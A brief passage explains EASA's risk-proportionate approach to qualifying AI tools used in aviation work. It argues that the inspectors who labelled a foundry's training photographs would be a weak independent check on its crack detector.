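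Under EASA's approach, an AI tool that an aviation company uses in its own work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on the outputs without such verification, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. By that standard, the inspectors who labelled the foundry's training photographs would be a poor check on its detector, because they would probably miss the same short cracks.
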